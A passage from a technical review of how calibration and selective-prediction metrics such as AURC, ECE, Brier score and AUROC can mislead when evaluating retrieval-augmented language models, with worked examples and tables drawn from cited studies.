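The 2018 paper corrects for this with excess AURC, which subtracts the best possible AURC for the model's error rate, r. In the five-answer example, it is 0.20 − 0.13 = 0.07. A perfect ranking scores 0 whatever the accuracy, but a random ranking's expected score still depends on the error rate. It is −(1 − r) ln(1 − r), which is 0.08 with the correct health document and 0.36 with the incorrect one. Excess AURC is therefore still a poor way to compare rankings across evidence conditions.

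*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticizes AURC for giving too much weight to errors made with high confidence. An error in the most confident answer raises the selective risk at every coverage, especially at low coverage, where there are few other answers. With 100 answers ranked by confidence, an error in first place adds about seven times as much to AURC as one in fiftieth place.

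The paper's alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of wrong answers given by the number of all questions, including those the system declined. An error in first place then adds only about twice as much as one in fiftieth. This version has a simple relation to AUROC and accuracy a:

AUGRC = a(1 − a)(1 − AUROC) + ½(1 − a)²

The formula comes from placing the cut-off at a randomly chosen answer and calculating how often a wrong answer is accepted. In the five-answer example, AUROC is 5/6 and accuracy is 0.6, so AUGRC is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. The 0.08 would remain even if the ranking were perfect. AUGRC corrects the weighting of errors but, like AURC, still combines ranking quality with accuracy. This is reasonable for choosing a whole system, since users care about both, but AUROC is clearer for comparing rankings alone.

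### Does declining the least confident answers help?

Han and colleagues tested this by setting aside a fifth of their 920 health questions and having each model answer only those on which it was most confident. The table shows the six models' average accuracy in the two hardest conditions.

| Target coverage | Incorrect document only | Change in points | Incorrect, then correct | Change in points |
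|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 41.3% | | 70.0% | |
| 75% | 40.1% | −1.2 | 75.9% | +5.9 |
| 50% | 40.4% | −0.9 | 77.6% | +7.6 |
| 25% | 39.2% | −2.1 | 79.7% | +9.7 |

With only the incorrect document, declining the least confident answers didn't help at any of the three levels. Even the most confident answers were wrong about six times in ten, so with any penalty above 0.65 a system would score higher by declining them all.

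The same method was useful when the prompt also contained the correct document. With a penalty of 3, answering every question would have lost 0.2 points per question, while giving only the most confident answers would have gained about 0.19 points per answer.

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. When they had only the incorrect document, reducing coverage from the most confident 75% of questions to the most confident 25% raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 34.9% to 50.0% but lowered Meditron3-8B's from 38.6% to 26.2%. The most confident 25% is only about 43 questions per model, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

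The target of 25% is also misleading, because the models answered 38.5% of the questions in the first condition and 40.2% in the second. Qwen3-4B gave so many answers the same very high confidence that no cut-off could separate them. With only the incorrect document, it answered 78.3% of the questions whether the target was 75%, 50% or 25%. A graph that labels its points by target coverage doesn't show these ties, so studies should also report the coverage they achieved, as Han and colleagues do. Their conflict-aware score, which adds a trained detector of confident errors, had far fewer ties.

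### What happens to the abstentions?

Zhou and colleagues leave replies such as "I don't know" out of their main Brier scores, while Liu and colleagues' marking rule counts them as wrong. In GRAB-RAG, Setiawan marks an abstention as right if the evidence was missing or misleading and as wrong otherwise. For the two policies that check the passages against the model's memory, he also sets the confidence of every abstention to zero.

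How abstentions are scored can matter more than any real difference between models. Suppose a model answers five of ten questions, each with a confidence of 0.9, and gets four right. It replies "I don't know" to the other five, each with a confidence of 0.2.

| Treatment of the five abstentions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.10 | 0.170 | 0.50 |
| Wrong, with the stated confidence of 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.105 | 0.92 |
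| Wrong, with confidence set to 0 | 0.05 | 0.085 | 0.92 |
| Right, with confidence set to 0 | 0.55 | 0.585 | 0.22 |

The model and its replies are the same in every row. Dropping the abstentions instead of counting them as wrong improves ECE from 0.15 to 0.10 but makes the Brier score and AUROC worse. The AUROC of 0.92 comes entirely from ranking "I don't know" below the real answers. Users can't use confidence to find the wrong answer among the five they see, because all five have the same confidence.

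Abstentions are hard to score partly because the confidence attached to them is ambiguous. A confidence of 0.2 may mean that the model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right, or that abstaining has a 20% chance of being the right decision. Low confidence is a good reason to abstain under the first meaning, but under the second it suggests that the model should have answered.

It is clear how to score an abstention when a rule outside the model withholds the answer, because the answer still exists. Researchers can mark it right or wrong, measure calibration on all the questions and report coverage separately. If the model itself declines, they can ask it for a best guess, although the extra request may change its behaviour. Without a best guess, the safest course is to report calibration for the answered questions, together with the number of abstentions and whether each was needless.

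### When the scores miss a change in behaviour

Setiawan's results show these problems in practice. The table covers three of the policies described earlier: the baseline, the instruction to abstain, and the check for conflicts between the passages and the model's memory.

| Policy | Answered, misleading | Answered, supportive | AURC | ECE, supportive | ECE, missing | ECE, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
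| Baseline | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.451 | 0.371 | 0.784 | 0.843 |
| Instruction | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0.434 | 0.416 | 0.692 | 0.739 |
| Conflict check | 13.3% | 33.4% | 0.451 | 0.141 | 0.950 | 0.948 |

The conflict check made the models decline far more questions than the instruction did, but its AURC was only slightly higher, at 0.451 compared with 0.434. The baseline's AURC was also 0.451, although it behaves very differently from the conflict check.

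AURC here ranks all replies by confidence, including abstentions. The check gives every abstention a confidence of zero, so correct and needless abstentions all go to the bottom of the ranking. The check replaced many wrong answers with correct abstentions and many correct answers with needless ones, and these effects probably nearly cancelled out in the average. AURC also requires a strict order, so with many replies tied at zero, its value can depend on how the software sorts the ties.

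Oddly, the check has its best ECE with supportive passages, where it declines two thirds of the questions, and its worst with missing passages, where declining is right. Setiawan compares the accuracy in each confidence bin with the bin's midpoint instead of its average confidence. A confidence of zero falls in the bin from 0 to 0.1, whose midpoint is 0.05. A system that always abstains correctly with zero confidence therefore has an ECE of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, almost exactly the result for missing passages. If it always abstained needlessly, its ECE would be 0.05, so a low ECE under this rule can be a sign of bad decisions.

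### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

The best-known current figures on abstention come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which tests what models know without retrieval. The test has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models get no documents or tools, and are told in the prompt that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

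The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. This is the scoring rule above with a penalty of 1, so a model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Only three of the 36 models first tested scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth.

The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

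hallucination rate = incorrect / (partly correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a fully correct one, not the share of its answers that are wrong. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures, and the final column excludes partly correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of right and wrong answers |
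|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, but the answers it gave were about as likely to be wrong. Haiku gave far fewer correct answers and declined to answer much more often. A user who wants as few false statements as possible would prefer Haiku, while one who needs answers and can check them might prefer GPT-5.

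Newer models score much higher on the index. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, listed GPT-6 Astra first with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43, so a model that declined every question would no longer rank near the top. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported that the hallucination rate at maximum effort had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy.

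Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. Together with its index of 43, this implies that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, for a hallucination rate of roughly 73%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. A model can reach such a rate even if it can answer very few questions correctly, as long as it declines nearly all the others.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low hallucination rates may suit systems with search tools, since a model that can detect gaps in its knowledge can search for the missing information. That is plausible for the decision to search, but the test doesn't cover what the model does with the results.

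## When do ECE, the Brier score and AUROC mislead about a retrieval system?

Retrieval affects how many answers a model gets right and how good the evidence behind them is. Both affect ECE, the Brier score and AUROC, even if the model's confidence in its answers stays the same. A change in any of these measures may therefore be weak evidence about the confidence itself.

Many of the examples below are calculations from published tables, mainly those of Han and colleagues, who tested six open models on 920 yes/no health questions. Others use invented numbers. Most of the remaining evidence also comes from small open models, often without retrieved documents.

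### Confidence that is always close to 1

If a model gives every answer a confidence of 1, each wrong answer has a squared error of 1 and each right answer has none, so the Brier score equals the error rate. ECE also equals the error rate, because all the answers fall into the top bin, where the gap between confidence and accuracy is 1 minus the accuracy. Neither measure then adds any information beyond accuracy.

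Qwen3-4B came close to this on the health questions. The error rates below are 1 minus the published accuracies.

| Documents | Error rate | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Correct, then incorrect | 0.134 | 0.124 | 0.126 |
| None | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.189 |
| Incorrect, then correct | 0.271 | 0.249 | 0.254 |
| Incorrect only | 0.589 | 0.575 | 0.579 |

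ECE is twelve times as high with the incorrect document as with the correct one, almost entirely because the model is less accurate. The published shifts in confidence imply that its average confidence was only 0.012 lower with the incorrect document, while its error rate was 0.538 higher. The model is still badly calibrated when the document is wrong.

Among models that always claim near-certainty, the most accurate one has the best ECE and Brier score. A better search engine would therefore seem to improve calibration by raising accuracy, even if the model ignored passage quality when stating its confidence. Reporting average confidence beside ECE makes this easy to spot.

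Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found similar saturation in verbal confidence. They asked five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to rate their answers from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of the 15,000 ratings were 90 or higher. In a separate prompt, the models could answer or pass, gaining 1 point for a right answer and losing 2 for a wrong one. Answering has a positive expected score when the chance of being right is above two thirds. The models passed on 26.8% of the questions they had rated 90 or higher, so these ratings didn't match their decisions.

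### Pooled results can hide poor calibration

A constant confidence can match a system's average accuracy but be wrong for each kind of evidence, as in the earlier Olympics example. Suppose a system retrieves good evidence for half of its questions and bad evidence for the other half. It is right 90% of the time with good evidence and 30% with bad evidence, and it gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. ECE over all the questions is 0, because the confidence is 0.3 too low with good evidence and 0.3 too high with bad evidence, and these errors cancel.

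*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) found this kind of cancellation in a model that picks from lists of options. ECE was 0.073 over all 1,065 items, but averaged 0.143 when calculated separately for each item type. The model was underconfident by 0.05 in the largest group, which had three to five options, and overconfident by 0.22 in the group with eleven or more. Some of the increase from 0.073 to 0.143 may be noise, because ECE tends to be too high in small groups.

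For that reason, *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of models that decide whether text is harmful, uses pooled ECE as its main measure. Llama-3.1-8B had a pooled ECE of 0.368, but 0.030 on harmful texts and 0.730 on benign ones. This split overstates the problem because it sorts the texts by the right answer. If ten texts each have a 0.7 chance of being harmful, a perfectly calibrated model calls all ten harmful with a confidence of 0.7. If seven of them turn out to be harmful, the model is right on those seven and wrong on the three benign ones, so it looks miscalibrated on both groups.

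Splitting RAG results by the kind of evidence raises a milder version of this difficulty. A misleading passage can look just like a gold one, so a confidence of 0.6 for both may be the best a model can do. The gaps of 0.3 therefore don't prove that the model overlooked a clue, but they do show how far off its confidence will be if one kind of evidence becomes more common.

### Pooled results can exaggerate discrimination

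A second system with the same accuracy might give every answer from good evidence a confidence of 0.9 and every answer from bad evidence a confidence of 0.3. It would be perfectly calibrated in both halves, but its AUROC within each half would be 0.5 because all the answers there are tied.

With 100 questions in each half, the system gives 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones, which makes 9,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 6,300 pairs, the two are tied in 3,000, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 300. Each tie counts as half, so the pooled AUROC is (6,300 + 1,500)/9,600, or 0.81.

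That figure is useful to someone who sees answers from both kinds of evidence, because most of the errors have low confidence. It doesn't help find the one answer in ten that is wrong despite good evidence.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) separates these two abilities with a formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUROC between groups

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both answers come from the same group. In the example, λ is 3,000/9,600, or about 0.31. AUROC is 0.5 within groups and 6,300/6,600, or 0.95, between them.

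Pooling can reverse the ranking of two methods, as *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns. Suppose a second method ignores the kind of evidence but, in each half, gives high confidence to 70% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.70 in each half and overall. The first method has the higher pooled AUROC, 0.81 to 0.70, although only the second can tell right answers from wrong ones within either half.

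A group can also be a single question that a model answers several times. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), one score based on token probabilities had a pooled AUROC of 0.799, but only 0.583 when answers were compared only with others to the same question. On average, 99% of the pairs in the pooled calculation compared answers to different questions, so the pooled figure mainly reflected differences in question difficulty.

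Many RAG studies score one answer per question, which makes λ zero if each question is its own group. Their AUROCs don't measure whether confidence would help a system choose between two answers to the same question, such as one from memory and one from the retrieved passages.

A pooled AUROC can be misread. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a score for detecting unsupported answers on RAGTruth, the collection of human-labelled RAG answers. AUROC was 0.556 overall, 0.524 for answers by Llama models and 0.509 for answers by GPT and Mistral models. The pooled figure is higher than either separate one, although the paper argues that pooling understates the score's value because the score points in opposite directions in the two families. By the formula above, the increase must come from pairs that compare answers from different families, which don't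 help in checking a single model's answers.

### When the mix of evidence changes

Developers may test a system on one mix of evidence and deploy it on another. For example, an index may go out of date, or users may start asking about subjects it covers poorly. The table shows the two invented systems as bad evidence becomes more common. Their accuracy and confidence with each kind of evidence stay the same.

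| Share of bad evidence | Accuracy | ECE, always 0.6 | AUROC, 0.9 or 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 80% | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.56 |

The first system's ECE is perfect only for the mix of good and bad evidence on which its confidence was set. If bad evidence rises from 50% to 80%, the system becomes overconfident by 0.18. The second system is perfectly calibrated in every row, but its AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.56 as the share of bad evidence rises to 95%. Someone monitoring AUROC could conclude that the model had become worse at recognizing errors, when only the search results had changed.

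AUROC also depends on the mix of errors. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) shows that when wrong answers are of two types, overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each type, weighted by how common each type is. This assumes that the right answers stay the same. If a score has an AUROC of 0.9 for wrong guesses and 0.5 for errors copied from misleading passages, its overall AUROC is 0.7 when the two types are equally common and 0.54 when nine errors in ten are copied.

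If a study publishes accuracy and average confidence in each bin for each kind of evidence, readers can recalculate ECE for their own mix of evidence, which they can't do from a single pooled figure. Developers would still have to estimate their mix by labelling a sample of real searches.

### A low ECE can come with little information

A model may have the best ECE in a table even though its confidence is of little use. The last column below, calculated from Han and colleagues' figures, gives the Brier score each model would get if it always stated its average accuracy as its confidence.

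| Model and documents | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron3-8B, incorrect then correct | 0.713 | 0.022 | 0.654 | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Meditron3-8B, correct only | 0.904 | 0.082 | 0.809 | 0.083 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, incorrect then correct | 0.815 | 0.035 | 0.799 | 0.125 | 0.151 |

When the incorrect document came first, Meditron3-8B had an excellent ECE of 0.022, but its Brier score was only 0.011 better than that of a constant forecast. Qwen3.5-9B had a slightly higher ECE in the same condition, but its Brier score beat that of its constant forecast by 0.026.

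Meditron also had a better ECE with the incorrect document first than with the correct document alone. Yet with the correct document alone, it was right far more often, and its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. The published shifts in confidence imply that it was underconfident in that condition, with an average confidence of about 0.82 against an accuracy of 0.904. ECE counts underconfidence as heavily as an equal amount of overconfidence, though overconfidence is usually more harmful.

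Ghosh and colleagues found that ECE and the Brier score can rank methods in opposite orders. They compared three sources of confidence on the same 842 questions, without giving the model any documents. One source was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state before it answers, and another was agreement among ten sampled answers.

| Source of confidence | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
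|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Verbal confidence had the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score. The models were right on 28% of the questions, and the calibrated verbal confidence stayed near 28%. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never exceeded 0.5. Agreement was further from the true accuracy at each level of confidence, but its resolution was twice as high, which was enough to give it a better Brier score.

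A method can have a better ECE and Brier score and still be the worse choice for a particular use. Ansari and Agrahari combined perplexity with a measure of how far an answer's content lies from the passages. On their edited answers, the combination lowered average ECE from 0.072 to 0.035 and the Brier score from 0.187 to 0.150, compared with recalibrated perplexity alone. They also set a threshold at which at least 95% of the flagged answers were unsupported. At that threshold, perplexity alone caught a median of 36.6% of the unsupported answers, while the combination caught 29.7%. A system that acts only on the clearest cases would therefore have done better with perplexity alone.

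### Brier scores change with accuracy

The uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score is a(1 − a), where a is accuracy. When better documents raise accuracy from 0.8 to 0.95, this term falls from 0.16 to 0.0475, and the Brier score may fall with it even if confidence is no more informative. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) warns of this problem for medical images, where the term depends on how common a disease is. In RAG, it depends on the model's own accuracy, so it can differ even between two models that answer the same questions from the same passages.

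A skill score corrects for this. It works like the one used for the Kalshi forecasts, with a constant forecast in place of the market price:

skill = 1 − Brier / (a(1 − a))

A perfect forecast gets a score of 1, and one that always states the average accuracy gets 0. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) recommends this kind of scaled score for comparing conditions with different rates. The table applies it to Qwen3.5-9B on the health questions.

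| Documents | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant forecast | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only | 0.945 | 0.040 | 0.052 | 0.23 |
| None | 0.872 | 0.084 | 0.112 | 0.25 |
| Correct, then incorrect | 0.836 | 0.118 | 0.137 | 0.14 |
| Incorrect, then correct | 0.815 | 0.125 | 0.151 | 0.17 |
| Incorrect only | 0.365 | 0.442 | 0.232 | −0.91 |

Adding the correct document halved the Brier score but left the skill score about the same, so the Brier score improved mainly because the model made fewer errors. The model's confidence became only slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.870 to 0.905. Similarly, Meditron's Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.083 in the earlier table correspond to nearly equal skill scores of 0.05 and 0.04. But with only the incorrect document, the skill score falls sharply, so accuracy alone can't explain that result.

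The skill score is very unstable when accuracy is high. If a model answers 99 of 100 questions correctly, each with a confidence of 1, its skill is 0.75 when its confidence in the one wrong answer is 0.5, but −0.01 when that confidence is 1.

A score near 0 also doesn't always mean the confidence is poor. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out that even perfect probabilities score about the same as a constant if the true chances are all close to the average. If every answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, no forecast can be expected to score better than one that assigns 0.7 to all of them.

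On yes/no questions, confidence in the chosen answer can't be lower than 0.5. With the incorrect document, Qwen3.5-9B was right only 36.5% of the time, so it couldn't give the constant forecast of 0.365, and its ECE had to be at least 0.135. Its actual ECE was 0.435, still far above this minimum.

### When ECE and the Brier score disagree

In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions in 15 languages, without retrieved documents. The table gives three of their results for Llama-3.1-8B, and the last two columns are calculated from those results.

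| Language | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Constant forecast | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.612 | 0.804 | 0.046 | 0.176 | 0.237 | 0.26 |
| French | 0.513 | 0.714 | 0.139 | 0.228 | 0.250 | 0.09 |
| Chinese | 0.231 | 0.506 | 0.419 | 0.196 | 0.178 | −0.10 |

Chinese has the worst ECE of all 15 languages but the second-best Brier score among the 14 other than English. The skill score partly explains this discrepancy. The model was wrong so often in Chinese that always stating a confidence of 0.231 would have given a Brier score of 0.178, and the model's actual score was worse.

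The ECE is harder to explain. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to low confidence on answers that were mostly wrong, which improves the Brier score. They report an average confidence of 0.232, with individual values close to it. But a model that gives confidences of about 0.23 and is right 23% of the time should have an ECE near 0.

In fact, the published confidences can't produce an ECE of 0.419. Averaging within bins lets errors cancel, so ECE can never exceed the average distance between each answer's confidence and its mark of 1 or 0. Average confidence was 0.222 on right answers and 0.236 on wrong ones, which gives:

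0.231 × (1 − 0.222) + 0.769 × 0.236 = 0.36

The average confidence of 0.232 is suspicious because the paper defines confidence as the largest of four probabilities that add up to 1, which must be at least 0.25. The ECE and the average confidence probably come from different calculations, so the case is weak evidence of a conflict between the two measures. It better supports checking ECE against average confidence and accuracy.

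Zhou, Zhang and colleagues advise against interpreting calibration measures when accuracy is at or below chance. That rule would be too strict for retrieval, because misleading passages can push accuracy below chance, as the incorrect health documents did, and that is when users most need a warning. A skill score reported alongside accuracy can still describe such a case.

### Why ECE is too high in small samples

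A perfectly calibrated model rarely has a measured ECE of 0. Even if answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time in the long run, 14 or 18 answers may be right in a bin of 20. ECE takes absolute values, so these chance deviations add up rather than cancel out. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) proves that the measured ECE is, on average, at least as high as the true calibration error of the binned confidences.

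For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected ECE is roughly:

0.8 × Σₖ (nₖ/N) × √(aₖ(1 − aₖ)/nₖ)

The table applies this formula to confidences spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, with the bins dividing that range.

| Questions | ECE from chance, 5 bins | ECE from chance, 10 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 920 | 0.023 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

Halving this error takes four times as many questions. Meditron's ECE of 0.022 on 920 questions is about what a perfectly calibrated model would get with five bins. Its weakness was a lack of information. The difference between its ECE and Qwen3.5-9B's 0.035 may be due to chance.

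The error also varies with accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) shows that, for a squared version of ECE, the error shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. With 100 answers in one bin, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 0.04 if it is right half the time and 0.017 if it is right 95% of the time. Poor evidence can therefore raise measured ECE slightly by lowering accuracy, even if the model remains perfectly calibrated.

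Wide bins can instead make ECE too low. Suppose 50 answers have a confidence of 0.82 and are right 92% of the time, and another 50 have a confidence of 0.88 and are right 78% of the time. A bin from 0.8 to 0.9 has an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.85, so the gap is 0 even though every confidence is off by 0.10.

Narrow bins make ECE noisier and wide bins hide more errors, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that researchers rarely justify the number of bins they use. The choice matters most when ECE is low. Changing from 10 bins to 15 raised the ECE of Ghosh and colleagues' probe from 0.034 to 0.050. But Llama-3.1-8B's average ECE over 14,000 questions in languages other than English stayed between 0.228 and 0.233 with 10 to 25 bins.

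### Remedies for binning and what they leave unsolved

**Adaptive bins** contain equal numbers of answers, as *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) explains. If most confidences lie between 0.9 and 1, several narrow bins cover that range and no bin is nearly empty. But the few low-confidence answers may then share one very wide bin, where overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out. If half the answers have a confidence of exactly 0.95, the bins can't hold equal numbers unless answers with the same confidence are split between bins.

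Another method, ECE-sweep, chooses the number of bins from the data. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes it as using as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises with confidence from each bin to the next. Misleading passages can make accuracy fall as confidence rises. In the ten-answer example with misleading passages, accuracy was 0.4 at a confidence of 0.6 but 0.2 at 0.9, so ECE-sweep would use a single bin and compare only average confidence with overall accuracy.

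Researchers can also estimate the upward bias and subtract it. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that this worked better than ECE-sweep when the model was perfectly calibrated. It concludes that the choice between the two methods depends on how miscalibrated researchers expect the model to be, but they are usually running the test to find that out.

*V-ECE* (2026) learns a correction to the confidences on one part of the data, then measures on another part how much the correction helps. A poor correction makes this estimate of calibration error too low, whereas noise makes ordinary ECE too high. Reporting both would give a rough range for the true error, but splitting the data leaves fewer answers for each step.

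**Smooth ECE** averages the errors of answers near each level of confidence, giving the closest ones the most weight, instead of sorting answers into bins. A small change in confidence therefore can't move an answer from one bin to another, but the result still depends on how wide a range of confidence each average covers. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.288 and a smooth ECE of 0.145 for one method applied to Llama-3.1-8B, so a reader can't compare one paper's ECE with another's smooth ECE.

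A low smooth ECE doesn't mean that confidence is informative either. After recalibration, Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE and a smooth ECE of 0.013 on TriviaQA, but its AUROC was 0.495 and its Brier score was 0.249, almost the same as the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 0.5. These figures need some caution, because other rows in the same table look inconsistent. One has an ECE of 0.001 and a Brier score of 0.307, although the Brier score of nearly calibrated confidence should hardly exceed 0.25.

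**Bootstrap intervals** show how much a result could vary by chance. Researchers draw a new sample of the same size from the test answers, allowing repeats, and recalculate the measure. They do this perhaps 2,000 times and report the range of the middle 95% of the results.

For ECE, these intervals are biased upward even more than the original estimate, because each new sample has the chance deviations of the original and some of its own. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues report an ECE of 0.046 for Llama-3.1-8B in English, with an interval from 0.039 to 0.088. For another model, Aya, they report an average of 0.2677 for the other languages, with an interval from 0.2674 to 0.2906. The measured value lies near the bottom of both intervals, so their upper ends are probably too high.

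The bootstrap also assumes that the answers are independent. If a system answers 41 questions three times each, as Sánchez's agents did, the bootstrap should resample whole questions, because resampling the 123 answers separately would make the interval too narrow. Even then, the interval doesn't account for a change in the evidence, since every resample comes from the same search results.

### Tied confidences

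Verbal confidence often takes only a few values. When Qwen3-32B stated its confidence in classification tasks, the five most common values made up 92% of the total, according to *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026). Because of ties like these, Qwen3-4B could not be set to answer a chosen share of the health questions.

The paper breaks the ties using the probabilities of the digits. If a model would write "95" with probability 0.6 and "85" with probability 0.4, its confidence becomes 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.91. With this method, the five most common confidence values made up just 1% of the total. AUROC rose by only 0.9 points, so most of the new distinctions added little to the ranking. The method needs token probabilities, which many closed models don't return.

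Ties at the top of the confidence scale limit how high AUROC can go. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and gives 90% of its answers the maximum confidence. Even if the other 10% are all wrong, they make up only a third of the errors. The remaining two thirds of the errors are tied with every right answer, so AUROC is at most 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.5, or 0.67.

This is close to what happens in practice. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that 87% to 97% of confidence ratings were at the ceiling, with AUROCs of 0.527 to 0.683. Confidence could not rank the answers at the ceiling against each other. Even the AUROC of 0.68 came from the 3% to 13% of answers below the ceiling, although that value usually suggests a modest ability to rank all of a model's answers.

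### AUROC with few errors

The precision of AUROC depends mainly on the smaller of the two groups, right answers or wrong ones. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) uses a simple formula for the standard error, where A is AUROC and m is the size of the smaller group:

standard error = √(A(1 − A)/m)

When the evidence is good, a model gives few wrong answers, so its AUROC can be imprecise even on a large set of questions. With the correct health document, Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.844 and Qwen3-4B had 0.700 on 920 questions, but their error rates correspond to only about 44 and 47 wrong answers. The formula gives standard errors of 0.055 and 0.067, and about 0.09 for the difference if the two results are treated as independent. The gap of 0.144 is less than twice that, so it could be due to chance.

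Estimating an AUROC of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.05 requires 64 answers in the smaller of the two groups, correct and wrong. A system that is wrong 5% of the time would need about 1,280 test questions to produce 64 wrong answers.

Very poor evidence also makes AUROC imprecise, because few answers are right. Ansari and Agrahari's AUROC of 0.200 for Qwen2.5-14B rests on only seven supported answers and has a standard error of 0.15 by this formula. Their bootstrap interval, from 0.069 to 0.398, is narrower than that standard error suggests. But every bootstrap sample draws its supported answers from the same seven, so the interval can't reflect kinds of supported answer missing from them.

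In small tests, the way AUROC is calculated can change which method ranks first. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) compared ways of detecting false answers on 30 long-answer questions, split into parts for training and testing. When it averaged the AUROCs of the separate parts, a method called Gated Hybrid came first with 0.731. When it pooled all the scores before calculating AUROC, Gated Hybrid fell to 0.688 and another method, CoCoA SP, came first with 0.728. The intervals overlapped, so neither ranking is good evidence that one method is better.

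## Which methods improve calibration under poor retrieval, and are the gains real?

Several methods reduce calibration error when retrieval is poor, and some still do so on ordinary search results. But a method can lower ECE just by shrinking every confidence score, and can raise AUROC by making the model give up on hard questions. A gain on one measure therefore needs checking against the other two and against accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

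### Rescaling confidence

Temperature scaling changes the confidences after the model has answered. It converts each confidence p to log-odds, divides by a number T called the temperature, and converts the result back:

new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/T)), where x = ln(p / (1 − p))

A temperature above 1 pulls every confidence towards 0.5. With T = 1.5, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.81 and one of 0.6 becomes 0.57. In the earlier ten-answer example, this has the following effect:

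| Passages | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.225 | 0.214 | 0.71 |
| Misleading | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.465 | 0.401 | 0.38 |

Temperature scaling can't change AUROC, because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. It also can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it, so it can't calibrate answers given 0.9 confidence that are right only 20% of the time.

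Xuan and colleagues applied a temperature of 1.5 to three search agents on three sets of questions. ECE fell by 0.025 to 0.072 and the Brier score by 0.012 to 0.061, while accuracy and AUROC stayed the same. They didn't fit the temperature to data, so this was a weak version of the method. On Natural Questions, their 3-billion-parameter agent had an accuracy of 43.1% and an ECE of 0.528. A temperature high enough to push every confidence to about 0.5 would have cut ECE to about 0.07, but users would have seen almost the same number beside every answer.

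### Rewarding calibrated confidence

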